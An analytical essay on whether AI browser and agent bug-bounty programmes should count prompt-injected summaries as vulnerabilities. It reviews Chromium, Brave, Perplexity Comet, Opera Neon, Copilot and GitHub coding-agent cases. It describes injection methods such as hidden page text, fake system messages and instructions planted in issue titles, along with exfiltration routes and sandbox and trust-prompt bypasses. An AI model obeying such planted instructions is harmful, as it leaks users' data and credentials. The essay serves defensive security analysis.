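
Browser makers had to decide which deceptions count as security flaws long before they added assistants. A web page can display almost anything within its own area of the window, including a picture of the padlock that browsers have used to mark a secure connection. Chromium treats a misleading interface as a security bug only if attackers are already using it to trick people, or if the reporter makes a convincing case that it would lead someone to make a wrong security decision or take another action with real security consequences. It usually considers what a "reasonable and prudent" user would do, someone who pays attention to the browser's security cues but isn't an expert.

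By this standard, a trick is a security bug if it convinces people that an attacker's website is their bank's, or makes a permission request appear to come from the wrong site. A trick that makes someone download an unexpected file is not, because Chromium considers running the file to be the security decision.

Chromium's *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* rank these deceptions by what the attacker can fake. Complete control over the site name in the address bar is rated High, the same level as reading another origin's data. An address-bar trick that works only for certain URLs is rated Low, and so is a fake on most other parts of the browser's interface. Chromium can leave a Low bug unassigned after 30 days at that level.

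The false heater summary ranks low on this scale because, although it may lead the shopper into a bad purchase, choosing a heater isn't a security decision. The comparison supports the exclusion and suggests that Chromium isn't making a special allowance for AI. Other companies also tolerated some visual deception before assistants existed. Brave's (2016) bounty policy, as updated in May 2021, excludes lookalike characters that attackers use in phishing, and The Browser Company now has an identically worded exclusion.

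A false summary would be harder to dismiss if a fake banking site made the assistant say the site was genuine and the user then entered a password. Chromium's rule on misleading interfaces is meant to protect this kind of decision. If the page had achieved the same deception by taking complete control of the address bar, Chromium would rate the flaw High. Its AI rules exclude misleading output, which suggests that Chromium would reject the report, but the report could still qualify under the "further harm" test.

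Where the message appears also matters. According to Chromium, when Chrome has to show trustworthy information, it makes the display overlap the browser's own interface, where a page cannot imitate it. The Gemini panel is also outside the page's area, so an injection can put an attacker's words where the page normally couldn't write. Malwarebytes warns that AI browsers make phishing through trusted parts of the interface more dangerous.

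Chromium could reply that a prudent user shouldn't rely on the panel for security indicators, because genuine ones appear only in the top part of the window. That would be reasonable if users knew this. Chromium's guidelines for AI features warn that models "can output very convincing text" and recommend showing users that a model produced the text and where its information came from. A summary clearly labeled as relying on the bank site's own claims would be less deceptive than a bare assurance that the site is genuine.

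### Keeping the assistant away from other sites

The trust-boundary argument works best for an assistant that can only read one page and write an answer. If the assistant can also open other sites, the shop's text may affect much more than the shop's summary. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Prompt injection flaw in Opera Neon*, describe how a request to summarize a page led Opera's AI browser to take an email address from another site and send it to an attacker. The argument therefore depends on the browser preventing one page from influencing what the assistant does on other sites.

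Parker describes Chrome's two main mechanisms for this. The first is the separate component, or gating function, that decides which origins the agent may use for each task. The permitted origins form two groups, one read-only and one read-writable, which Google calls Agent Origin Sets. Information from either group can go only to the read-writable origins.

Suppose the shopper asks the agent to compare the heater with a rival model and buy the better one from the shop. The process would work roughly as follows:

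1. A planning model proposes the sites it needs. The gating function decides whether they are relevant to the task.
2. The gating function makes the shop read-writable and the rival manufacturer's site read-only. The shopper's mail is in neither group.
3. Hidden text on the shop's page persuades the planning model to open the mail.
4. The gating function considers the request without having read the hidden text. Mail has nothing to do with comparing heaters, so it refuses.

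Chrome also checks web addresses that the model writes and allows only known, public ones. This prevents the agent from leaking stolen text by putting it in an address and opening the page. The check follows fixed rules, so injected instructions can't override it.

The other mechanism, the User Alignment Critic, is a separate model built with Gemini. Before the agent carries out an action, the critic checks whether it serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so a page cannot inject instructions into it directly. When it rejects an action, the planning model has to try another, and after repeated failures the agent can hand control back to the user.

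These protections are weaker when a task legitimately requires access to both sites. A shopper returning a faulty heater might ask the agent to find the order confirmation in their email and complete a form on the shop's website. An injection on the shop's page could contain instructions to copy other emails into the form. Agent Origin Sets would allow data to move from the email site to the shop's site. The critic might stop the copying, but the user did ask the agent to fill in the form, and the critic has only limited information about what the agent is entering.

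The critic is also unlikely to catch a manipulated comparison. If hidden text causes the planning model to rate the shop's heater as better, adding it to the basket looks exactly like the task the shopper requested. An injection that would only have produced a false answer in a summary has now influenced a purchase. Chrome's agent tries to get the user's approval before completing a purchase, so the final protection is the user's judgement.

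Google's first release had no read-only group, and Parker didn't explain how that release treated sites the agent only needed to read. Chrome also scans every page the agent sees for injections and blocks actions based on any it detects, but Parker acknowledged that the scanner cannot catch everything.

Google pays researchers who defeat these protections. According to The Hacker News (2025), Chrome's reward programme offered up to $20,000 for indirect injections that:

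- carry out rogue actions without confirmation
- exfiltrate sensitive data without giving the user an effective chance to approve
- bypass a safeguard that should have stopped the attack

A researcher who gets the agent into the shopper's mail but can't send anything out could benefit from the payment for bypassing a safeguard. Google's separate AI VRP would probably reject that finding. The safeguard payment may have changed, because Gangwar (2026), in *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs*, reported that Google cut Chrome's rewards in May 2026 and revised them again on 13 October.

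### Pages with more than one author

Parker named user reviews and embedded frames among the places where injections can appear. In both cases, the attacker may be someone other than the page's author, which undermines the premise that the attacker already controls what the page says.

A stranger who reviews the heater can add a false opinion to the shop's page but can't delete other customers' complaints, so an accurate summary would still mention them. If the review contains a successful injection, the assistant may leave out every complaint. The comparison with an author who edits the page doesn't apply here, because the injection gives the stranger control over how other people's words appear in the summary.

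A browser maker could reply that the shop chose to publish the review. Browsers generally treat everything on the shop's origin as the shop's responsibility, and if a reviewer runs a script there, the shop has to fix its website. The shop can do so because there are well-established ways to stop a review from running as code. But it has no comparable way to recognise every ordinary sentence that a language model might mistake for an instruction, so it can't fully meet that responsibility.

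Embedded frames are a more direct problem for the argument, because a frame can come from a different origin than the page around it. The heater page might contain another company's advertisement in a frame. The same-origin policy stops the advertisement's scripts from reading or changing the rest of the shop's page. But if the assistant combines the page and the frame in one input, text in the advertisement can change what the assistant says about the heater. This lets the advertiser influence how the shop's content is presented, which the browser would normally prevent.

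Chromium still counts frames as part of the page content that it expects to affect an answer. This is consistent with its stated goal of preventing the *disclosure* of information between origins, since the advertiser learns nothing about the shop or the shopper. But security also includes integrity, or protection against unauthorised changes, and the false summary violates it. Google recognises some risk from frames, since the full design of Agent Origin Sets hides a frame from the agent if the frame's origin is unrelated to the task. The FAQ doesn't require the same separation for a summary.

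### Text that only the assistant receives

Hidden text is a problem for the argument even when the shop wrote the whole page. If the shop deletes the safety complaints, every visitor, including competitors and regulators, can see what the page now claims. With a hidden instruction, the shop can leave the complaints on display but keep them out of the summary, giving the assistant's users a different account of the heater than visitors see.

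Websites can already show different versions of a page to different visitors, so this ability isn't entirely new. The shopper could also read the visible page and notice the contradiction. But people often ask for a summary to avoid reading the whole page, which makes this check less useful.

Chromium excludes hidden text for mostly practical reasons. Chrome may detect, remove or give less weight to invisible content, but Chromium says it can't do this in every case. Ordinary pages contain text that isn't always visible, such as closed menus and descriptions for screen readers, and some of it helps an assistant understand the page. This is a good reason not to treat every failure to remove hidden text as a vulnerability, but it doesn't show that the resulting false summaries are harmless.

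### Other browser makers

Brave's 2021 policy has no rule on prompt injection, but it excludes reports of scam sites in Brave's search results and directs them to a separate address for abuse. Chromium similarly separates misleading output from security flaws. When Brave later released AI browsing for early testing, it offered double its usual rewards for valid, in-scope security issues in the feature and warned that its safeguards did not eliminate prompt injection.

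Mozilla's 0DIN rules apply to other companies' products, so they don't show how Mozilla treats reports of manipulated answers in Firefox. It is also unclear how Perplexity treats such reports about Comet.

Opera's handling of the Neon flaw shows how a vendor can wrongly reject a serious report at triage. Brave's researchers reported the leak on 14 October 2025, and Opera closed the report as "Not Applicable" three days later. On 20 October, Opera told Brave that it had dismissed the report by accident, and it confirmed a fix the next day. Chaikin and Sahib don't explain the mistake. The attack began with hidden text and a request for a summary, like the attacks in the reports that Chromium and The Browser Company exclude. Anyone triaging such a report therefore has to check what the attack ultimately does before rejecting the report.

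## The case that manipulated answers should count

Critics of the exclusion make three separate claims:

1. Users trust the assistant's voice more than the page's, so a page that controls the answer gains influence it did not have before.
2. The flaw that alters a summary is the same one that later leaks data.
3. Vendors that close reports for low impact will sometimes close a severe one by mistake.

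Much of the evidence comes from companies with a commercial interest. Brave competes with the browsers it criticises and is building its own browsing agent, and several others sell security products or audits. Vendors have confirmed many of the flaws, so bias is more of a concern in judging how dangerous a flaw was than whether it existed.

### The assistant's voice

The most direct support for the claim about trust is *ChatGPhish*, which the security company Permiso published on 29 May 2026. Permiso researcher Andi Ahmeti planted instructions in the introductory page of a GitHub project, opened the page in Firefox and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT described the project correctly, then added a notice about a new device on the user's account, with a link to an attacker's site. Nothing showed that the notice came from the page. The attack also worked from an ordinary web page.

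In another version, the notice contained a QR code. A user who scans the code opens the attacker's site on a phone, so the desktop browser can't preview or block the address. ChatGPT also loaded images in the answer automatically, so each time the answer appeared, the attacker's server could record the user's IP address, some browser details and the exact time.

That leak is small, because the heater shop, like anyone who runs a website, already sees its visitors' IP addresses. The request is more useful to someone who can write on a page but doesn't run the site. It also reveals that a visitor read the page through ChatGPT. The Browser Company's rules would exclude a report of this leak alone.

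Permiso first reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April. OpenAI marked the report "Not Reproducible" the next day because it lacked detail. On 1 May, Permiso submitted a fuller version, which OpenAI classed as "Not Applicable" and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. The duplicate label doesn't show whether OpenAI considered the issue a vulnerability.

In TechNadu's *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally*, Ahmeti said that the model was not the main problem. He wanted the software that displays the answer to make links from a page look different from the assistant's own, stop loading outside images automatically and treat QR codes as web addresses. These proposals support the critics' case, because labelling a link is the kind of specific remedy that OpenAI asks for when a flaw is not on its list.

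People are more likely to expect a real notice about their ChatGPT account in ChatGPT than on a stranger's GitHub page, which weakens an objection vendors could raise, that any web page can display a fake security alert. Ahmeti said that injected text became much more convincing inside the assistant's interface (Underhill, 2026, *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*). That is the impression of a researcher who already knew about the trick. The claim is plausible but unmeasured, because Permiso didn't show the same warning to some people on a page and to others in a summary and compare how many clicked.

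The Hacker News (2026) reported that hidden instructions in a legitimate-looking article could make BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser, produce a summary that tricked users into approving an authorisation step. The developers have since patched the flaw. Granting authorisation is a security decision, unlike choosing a heater, so a similar flaw in Chrome would be more likely to meet Chromium's test of further harm.

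### Why Microsoft accepted a manipulated summary

Microsoft's response to a similar attack at first seems to set a precedent for the critics. In January 2026, Permiso reported that text in an email could make Copilot add a fake security alert to the email's summary. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares three ways of requesting a summary. Outlook's "Summarize" button sometimes refused to process the suspicious email and sometimes summarised it normally. The Copilot panel in Outlook was usually cautious, while Copilot in Teams was the most likely to add the attacker's text.

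Microsoft reproduced the problem within five days, finished releasing a fix on 11 March and assigned the vulnerability CVE-2026-26133. But besides the fake alert, Permiso reported making Copilot look up the user's recent Teams messages and put information from them into the attacker's link, so a click could send that information to the attacker.

Microsoft's title for the CVE includes "information disclosure", according to the record in GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database. That fits Microsoft's severity table, which rates leaks but not manipulated output. The case therefore supports the vendors' main reply to the critics, that severe cases already qualify because of their outcome. It doesn't show how Microsoft would have treated the fake alert alone. Google's phishing category probably wouldn't cover that alert, because only one user would see it.

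The fix may still have helped with the alert. Permiso reports that Microsoft traced part of the problem to how some versions of Copilot displayed and handled links. If Microsoft made links in summaries safer, that may have protected users from ordinary phishing links as well as links carrying their messages.

### False answers about something else

In January 2026, *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, described a problem that is harder to reconcile with the trust-boundary argument. The consultancy planted false information in a GitHub file and a PDF. After reading them, browser agents said that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, or recommended a fictitious company that supposedly made AI training a hundred times cheaper. Trail of Bits didn't name the products because their vendors had declined coordinated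 disclosure.

One file contained a made-up company policy requiring the agent to answer from the file's contents. The file also told the agent to describe it as a document about butterflies if the user asked for a summary. A user who checked the summary would see nothing suspicious and could then get a false answer to a later question about the Moon.

Hidden text can also affect answers about subjects other than the page itself. A document that supposedly covers butterflies shouldn't change an answer about the Moon landing. Similarly, a shopper might read a shop's heater page and then ask whether a rival manufacturer has recalled its heaters. If hidden text on the page makes the assistant invent a recall, the shop has gained influence over an answer that it couldn't get by editing its description of its own heater.

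Microsoft and Chromium would probably still exclude the invented recall, because their rules exclude manipulated or misleading output in general. The trust-boundary argument justifies only a narrower exclusion. Microsoft and Chromium could defend the broader one on practical grounds, since triagers would otherwise have to decide which page should have influenced each answer, which might be difficult in a long conversation involving many pages.

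The false answer in this example affects only the current conversation. An injection that plants a memory could cause the same false answer in later ones.

### How a false answer becomes a leak

The claim that false summaries and data leaks share a cause is easiest to assess with Trail of Bits' trust-zone model. It divides an AI browser and its surroundings into four zones:

- the *chat context*, which includes the conversation and the agent's working state
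- *third-party servers*, where the language model usually runs
- *browsing origins*, the separate websites that hold the user's data
- the *external network*, which includes attackers' sites and files

Data often has to move between zones for the agent to be useful. Trail of Bits names four kinds of movement that become violations when controls are inadequate.

| Violation | What moves | In the heater example |
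|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted text enters the chat context | The assistant receives the shop's hidden instructions |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | Sensitive data moves from a website into the chat context | The assistant reads the shopper's mail |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | Data from the chat context changes something on a website or in the browser | The assistant changes the recovery address |
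| CTX_OUT ("context out") | Data from the chat context leaves in an outside request | The assistant sends the mail to the attacker |

An attacker needs only INJECTION to cause a false answer. Adding CTX_OUT lets the attacker obtain the conversation, and adding CTX_IN as well lets them steal data from other websites. Combining INJECTION with REV_CTX_IN can allow a less obvious attack. In one test, the user asked for a summary, and the agent opened a login link that silently signed the user in to the attacker's account. The user might then enter private information there, thinking the account was their own.

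Critics can point out that all these attacks begin with INJECTION. Vendors can answer that theft requires further failures, which they can prevent separately and already pay researchers to find. The model supports both statements. The two sides still disagree about whether a report showing only the first step gives the vendor useful information.

### Three requests for a summary

Brave's researchers found leaks in three products, and each attack began when the user, or the researcher playing the user, requested a summary.

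The first was the 2025 attack on Perplexity's Comet, which obtained a login code from the user's Gmail. According to Brave's *Agentic Browser Security*, the instructions were hidden behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. Comet replied to that comment with the user's email address and the code, so the attacker could take over the user's Perplexity account.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July, and Perplexity deployed a fix within two days. Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. The attack appeared to be blocked on 13 August. Brave published its findings a week later, then discovered that similar attacks still worked and reported the problem again. Perplexity's head of communications said the company had fixed the flaw and worked with Brave through its bounty programme, according to PPC Land. In October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) reported another way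 to inject instructions into Comet.

Perplexity knew about this kind of attack before Comet's launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes an audit that Perplexity commissioned, including tests from April 2025. The auditors disguised instructions as security checks, system messages, user requests or directions for summarising the page. With these techniques, they built several exploits that sent the user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server when the user asked for a summary.

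Perplexity's security lead said that the audit had helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Brave's discovery in July suggests that blocking those attacks had not removed the underlying weakness. The agent's own resistance was also erratic. In the audit, a fake system message worked while it contained accidental spelling mistakes, but the agent recognised it as fraudulent once the auditors corrected the spelling.

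Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated an attack on Opera Neon that took the email address from the user's Opera account page. They warned that the same method could expose credit card details if the user was logged in to a bank, but did not demonstrate this. Opera fixed the flaw on the day its team noticed the report. It rated the flaw low-risk, however, partly because luring a user to the page took effort and the attack worked only 10 per cent of the time in Opera's own tests.

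The third product was Tabstack, a Mozilla cloud service that lets AI agents browse the web. In Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI*, the researchers asked Tabstack to summarise a page containing invisible instructions. The agent went to a form on an attacker's site, entered the conversation history and submitted it, without ever producing a summary. Mozilla confirmed the flaw on 14 May 2026, a day after Brave reported it, and confirmed a fix on 1 June.

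The leaked history contained the researchers' request and the context the agent had accumulated during the task. The same attack would be more serious after a long session involving private documents. Tabstack let developers supply a written restriction on the agent's behaviour but didn't set one by default.

### Whether the smaller finding would have helped

Each of these reports demonstrated a leak, so a programme that judges by outcome could accept it without paying for false summaries. A critic would answer that a report of only a false summary in Opera Neon might have exposed the same weakness sooner. Opera's response gives this some support. While working on the flaw, its engineers considered separating the user's prompt more clearly from the page's content, which could also make false summaries less likely. Opera could have recognised the value of that change without evidence of a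 stolen email address.

But vendors already know that pages can inject instructions. Fortune (2025) reported in December that OpenAI considered prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI therefore learns little from another false summary unless it reveals how to get around a particular safeguard. By contrast, a report that an agent can open a user's mailbox and send its contents to a stranger identifies controls that engineers can repair.

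Brave's comparison of Tabstack with Cotypist, an autocomplete tool that runs entirely on a Mac, also favours judging by outcome. Text planted in a document made Cotypist suggest "banana" in a sentence about London's weather, and Brave warned that similar instructions could make it suggest the user's credentials. Both products had the same underlying weakness, but Brave considered the Cotypist flaw more manageable because Cotypist cannot act on its own and the user has to press a key to accept each suggestion.

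Trail of Bits' main long-term remedy would also treat leaks and false answers differently. It would extend the same-origin policy to agents by tracking the origins of everything in the chat:

- With no outside origin in the chat, the agent can make requests freely.
- With one origin, it can send requests only to that origin.
- With several, it cannot send requests at all, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the output.

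Under these rules, an assistant that has read the heater page couldn't open the shopper's mail. It could still give a false summary, because the rules restrict requests, not answers. A vendor can therefore fix one problem without fixing the other, even though both begin with the same weakness.

The rules would also allow some leaks. With only the heater page in the chat, the agent could send the shopper's earlier questions to the shop. A similar problem arises on sites that contain both private data and other people's posts. Trail of Bits sent an Instagram user a message that made the agent collect contact names or parts of private messages when the user asked for a summary. The agent could send these to the attacker through Instagram's own chat, which would count as a request to the permitted origin. Because the origin rules offer little protection here, preventing the injection itself matters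 more, and the argument about a shared flaw is strongest.

### Reports that vendors closed

Opera closed the Neon report as "Not Applicable" and reversed that decision three days later. The reason it gives has nothing to do with low impact, so the case is weaker support for the third claim than it seems. The submission included a detailed demonstration but no written reproduction steps, so the system rejected it as a placeholder and the security team didn't notice it. Staff found it during a routine manual check, one day before Brave planned to publish. Paying for false summaries would not have prevented this mistake, though earlier human review might have.

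Perplexity's handling of a report from ActiveFence, another security company, is better evidence. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) describes how hidden text made Comet show a fake usage limit and an "upgrade" link when the user asked about a page. The link led to a convincing imitation of Perplexity's payment page, built to collect card details. ActiveFence later hid the instructions in a Google document, first as white text and then in a tiny image's description. A reader was unlikely to find them there, but Comet still followed them.

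| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 September | ActiveFence submits the report to Perplexity's bounty programme |
| 25 September | Perplexity marks it "non-applicable" |
| 30 September | ActiveFence asks for permission to publish |
| 6 October | ActiveFence publishes |
| 9 October | Perplexity reclassifies the flaw as "Markdown/HTML Injection" and raises its severity |
| 11 October | ActiveFence temporarily removes its article so that Perplexity can fix the flaw |
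| 15 October | ActiveFence republishes the article with more detail |

Perplexity raised the severity even though the attack stole nothing by itself, since the victim still had to follow the link and enter payment details. Most programmes that exclude manipulated answers would probably exclude this one too. But the new classification gives triagers a familiar reason to accept it, namely that the assistant displayed an attacker's formatting and links as part of its own answer. Perplexity could treat that display as the flaw without accepting every manipulated summary. The timing suggests that publicity may have influenced the decision, but ActiveFence doesn't explain why Perplexity changed its mind.

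LayerX, which sells browser security, has made the most serious complaint about Perplexity's triage. It found that instructions in a link could make Comet collect a user's emails and calendar entries, disguise them with simple encoding and send them to an attacker. LayerX reported the injection and the data theft separately in August 2025. According to CyberInsider, Perplexity saw "no security impact" and marked both reports "not applicable". If LayerX demonstrated the theft as it describes, the second report should have qualified under any programme that bases eligibility on outcomes.

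A report to Anthropic that October exposed a problem with the categories themselves. The researcher Johann Rehberger found that injected instructions could make Claude save private data to a file and upload it to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own file service. The data could include past conversations stored by Claude's memory feature. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. Five days after he submitted it, an update to *Claude Pirate* (2025), a post on his blog Embrace The Red, said that Anthropic had confirmed such leaks were in scope and had blamed a "process hiccup".

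That answer helps fill a gap in Anthropic's written policy, which still didn't mention prompt injection in May 2026. It also shows how an exclusion for model behaviour can end up excluding a data leak. Every injection involves the model behaving badly, so a triager who rejects the report on that basis may never consider where the data went.

Vendors can fairly say that LayerX's and Rehberger's reports needed better triage under the existing rules. Accepting every manipulated answer might make triage worse, because staff would have to read more minor reports before reaching the serious ones. Requiring triagers to record the furthest effect a report demonstrates before they close it would be an easier safeguard.

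These cases can't show how often vendors make such mistakes, because researchers have more reason to publish when a report is wrongly closed than when it is rightly closed. Vendors would have to release figures on closed and reopened reports to settle the question.

### Evidence of real harm

Almost all the attacks above were demonstrations by researchers. For the Copilot flaw, GCVE's record includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no known exploitation. CISA made that assessment on 16 March 2026, only days after the flaw became public, so it is weak evidence about later exploitation.

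OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, still considers prompt injection the greatest risk to applications built on language models. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reported that it came first for the third time in the list published on 4 August. It would have fallen outside the top ten if the ranking had used only recorded incidents. According to Invicti, a security company, practitioners' votes make up three-quarters of the ranking and incident data one-quarter, so first place mostly reflects experts' concern.

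OWASP attributes the low count to defenders stopping many attacks before they can enter a public database. This is plausible, and it fits Chen and colleagues' finding that injections copied unchanged from live websites rarely succeed. But the count could also be low because criminals still find ordinary phishing easier.

Incident records are especially likely to miss false answers. Somebody whose account is taken over will probably notice, but a shopper who reads a favourable summary of a dangerous heater has little reason to suspect an injection. Vendors that don't treat the summary as a vulnerability won't issue a CVE for it. The shortage of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that manipulated answers are harmless, but it also means critics of the exclusion lack evidence that such answers commonly cause serious harm.

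OWASP ranks misinformation separately from prompt injection and moved it from ninth place to seventh in 2026. Unlike prompt injection, misinformation is among the leading risks by recorded incidents. OWASP's definition covers false or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a person's decision or an automated process, which would include the heater summary. However, the causes OWASP lists include invented facts, ambiguous prompts and biased data, none of which requires an attacker. The incidents support the critics' view that people act on what assistants tell them, but they don't show how often a planted instruction was responsible.

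## Whether the user's permission makes an action acceptable

An assistant that can use tools usually works with its user's access, including logged-in accounts and saved cards. If it mistakes a stranger's review on a heater's product page for a request from the user, the stranger in effect uses that access. This is called the confused-deputy problem, and it is why bug-bounty programmes that exclude false summaries still pay for reports of unauthorised actions.

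A new recovery address can be routine or the start of an account takeover, depending on whether the user agreed to it. An action alone rarely shows that anything is wrong, because people legitimately change their recovery addresses and send order confirmations to shops. Vendors and researchers often disagree about what counts as agreement, and their disputes involve four situations.

| Situation | In the heater example | Usual treatment |
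|---|---|---|
| No permission asked | The assistant changes the recovery address without asking | Accepted |
| Permission asked and bypassed | The assistant normally asks before changing settings, but the injection gets around the check | Accepted |
| Permission given once for a class of actions | The shopper has let the assistant change any setting without asking, and the injection takes advantage of that | Often excluded |
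| Permission given after the user was misled | The assistant asks to "save delivery details", the shopper agrees, and the recovery address changes | Disputed |

### Coding agents that run without approval

Coding agents on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, often act without asking anyone. Outsiders can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed code change), and GitHub's automation service, GitHub Actions, can start an AI agent as soon as either one arrives. The agent often runs on a machine that also holds the project's passwords and access keys. The project's maintainers approved this setup, but nobody approves the individual commands.

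The security researcher Aonan Guan obtained credentials from three such agents, working with researchers from Johns Hopkins University on two of them. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a repost of Guan's article of 15 April, describes a different route for each:

- Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. Guan put instructions in a pull request's title. The agent ran the commands and posted the credentials in a public comment, as if they were a security finding.
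- Google's Gemini CLI Action helps to manage issues. Instructions in an issue's title and comments made the agent publish its own access key in a comment.
- GitHub's Copilot Agent writes code for the issues that people assign to it. Guan hid instructions in a part of an issue that GitHub doesn't display. Once somebody assigned the issue, the agent put encoded credentials in a file and included the file in a pull request.

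The first two attacks could start without any action by a maintainer. The third needed someone to assign the issue, but that person saw only a harmless request. GitHub had added three safeguards to Copilot, including a firewall, and Guan bypassed all of them. The firewall allowed traffic to GitHub because the agent has to deliver its work there, so the attack sent the credentials out through GitHub too.

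To limit the danger from pull requests, GitHub by default withholds a project's secrets when the request comes from an outsider's copy of the project. Some projects override this setting.

| Agent | Company's response | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Rated the flaw Critical, blocked one command and expanded the documentation | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Accepted the report | $1,337 |
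| Copilot Agent | Closed the report as a known issue it could not reproduce, then reopened it | $500 |

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reported that none of the companies had published an advisory or assigned a CVE. Projects often pin an agent to one version, and without a CVE their security scanners won't warn them that the version is unsafe. The article describes Google's payment as undisclosed, so the $1,337 figure comes from Guan alone.

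Anthropic's payment looks oddly small for the severity score it gave the flaw. Guan reported the flaw in October 2025, and in November Anthropic raised the score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100. It told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Anthropic then blocked the command that had exposed the credentials, but Guan noted that other commands could also expose them.

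Two clauses in Anthropic's May 2026 bounty policy, published months later, are consistent with this response. Anthropic offers $100, at its discretion, for reports that lead it to document a security risk. It also treats flaws in its GitHub Actions tools as "non-core" unless they affect something it defines as core. Both clauses suggest that Anthropic expects maintainers to bear much of the risk when they let an agent read strangers' text.

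Maintainers do not always understand what they have approved, which makes that expectation less fair. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* describes an example configuration from Anthropic that let anyone start the agent. Anthropic warned in its documentation that the setting was risky, but many projects copied the example.

Criminals have already used this kind of attack. In February 2026, attackers planted instructions in the title of an issue for Cline, a coding tool whose developers used Claude to sort incoming issues. The attackers stole a key for publishing software and released an unauthorised version of a package.

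In June, Microsoft (2026) reported another way to extract secrets from Claude Code Action, Anthropic's general-purpose agent for GitHub. The agent could strip credentials from the environment where it ran commands, but its separate file-reading tool lacked this protection. Like Guan's finding, this suggests that blocking routes to credentials one at a time is a poor substitute for keeping them away from the agent.

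### Permission checks that fail

If a product is supposed to ask the user's permission before acting and an injection bypasses that step, the vendor has a specific control to fix. This is why Anthropic accepts reports of bypassed command-approval prompts in Claude Code.

While Anthropic works on its broader fix, it may close such reports as duplicates, and it pays a single bounty for all flaws that share an underlying cause. This avoids paying repeatedly for flaws in a mechanism that engineers are already replacing. But outsiders can't see which bypasses the new mechanism will stop, so a researcher could do original work and earn nothing.

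A flaw that let Claude Code write outside a project without asking the user received a CVE. Claude Code runs some commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that should keep them from changing anything outside the project. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail*, a sandboxed command couldn't write outside the project, but it could create a symbolic link (a file that redirects programs to another location) pointing there. Claude Code's main process, which ran outside the sandbox, would then follow the link and write there.

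A researcher reported the flaw through HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bug bounty. Wiz's *CVE-2026-39861* lists a severity of 10 out of 10 under one version of the CVSS scale and 7.7 under a newer version.

A permission check can also come too late. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (25 May 2026) describes three reported flaws that took effect before the user had consented to anything. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review it and opened it in Claude Code. The program read the project's settings, which could contain a command that ran automatically, before asking whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by waiting for the user's answer before processing the project's settings.

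For an agent on GitHub, the important permission is often the right to start it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Claude Code Action accepted requests from any account that GitHub labelled as a bot, assuming an administrator had installed the bot. But anyone can register a bot and use it to open an issue on a public project. The researcher RyotaK used this gap to deliver an injection aimed at the project's secrets. Only one of the agent's two modes also checked that the requester was human.

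Another variant of the attack exploited the delay between a trusted person's issue starting the agent and the agent reading it. The agent correctly checked the trusted person's identity, but it read text that an attacker had edited during that delay.

### Permission for a whole class of actions

Constant permission requests make an agent tedious to use, so most products let people approve many actions at once. Claude Code has a mode that accepts all edits to files in the current folder. Other software may later run some of those files, so it could run malicious code added by an edit. Under Anthropic's bounty policy, the user who turned the mode on is responsible for this risk.

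This is reasonable for users who understand how the project's files work, but harsher on those who let the agent edit text without realising that an edited file might run automatically.

The Browser Company has a similar rule for connected services. It excludes injections that arrive through tools "the user has explicitly agreed to fully trust", as well as data that the assistant writes to those tools. If the shopper has agreed to fully trust a mail service and an attacker emails the shopper instructions for the assistant, the company could reject a report about the resulting leak.

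But trusting a mail service is different from trusting everyone who can send an email. Anthropic warns in its engineering post that a connector that passes a security review can still deliver a stranger's malicious text. A remote tool can also change after the user has approved it. The Browser Company's exclusion is easiest to defend if "fully trust" involves a clear warning about both risks.

When a developer first opens a project, a coding agent asks whether to trust the folder. Saying yes is often the broadest permission the developer gives. *TrustFall*, published by the security company Adversa AI on 7 May 2026, showed how much that answer could authorise. A project can define MCP servers, which are helper programs that give an agent extra tools. In Claude Code, a malicious project could also include settings that approved its own servers. These servers started as soon as the developer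 trusted the folder, and they had the developer's full access to the computer, including files outside the project.

Anthropic declined the report because it considers trusting the folder to be consent to everything in the project's configuration. In its view, servers that start after the user says yes are behaving as designed. Anthropic had fixed an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-59536, in which the servers started before the trust question appeared. It regarded that as a violation of the boundary because the user had not yet agreed.

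Adversa AI accepted that Anthropic could draw the boundary there, but argued that users weren't giving informed consent. In an older version of the question, Anthropic warned that the project's configuration could run code and let the developer trust the folder without starting the servers. In the newer version, Anthropic asked whether the developer had created or trusted the project and mentioned that Claude could "read, edit, and execute files here". The word "here" suggests a restriction to the folder, which didn't apply to the servers.

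Two rival products show that a better permission question is possible. Google's Gemini CLI listed the servers by name, and Cursor's tool gave a general warning about them. GitHub's Copilot CLI and Claude Code did neither. All four had "yes" as the default answer, so pressing Enter started the servers.

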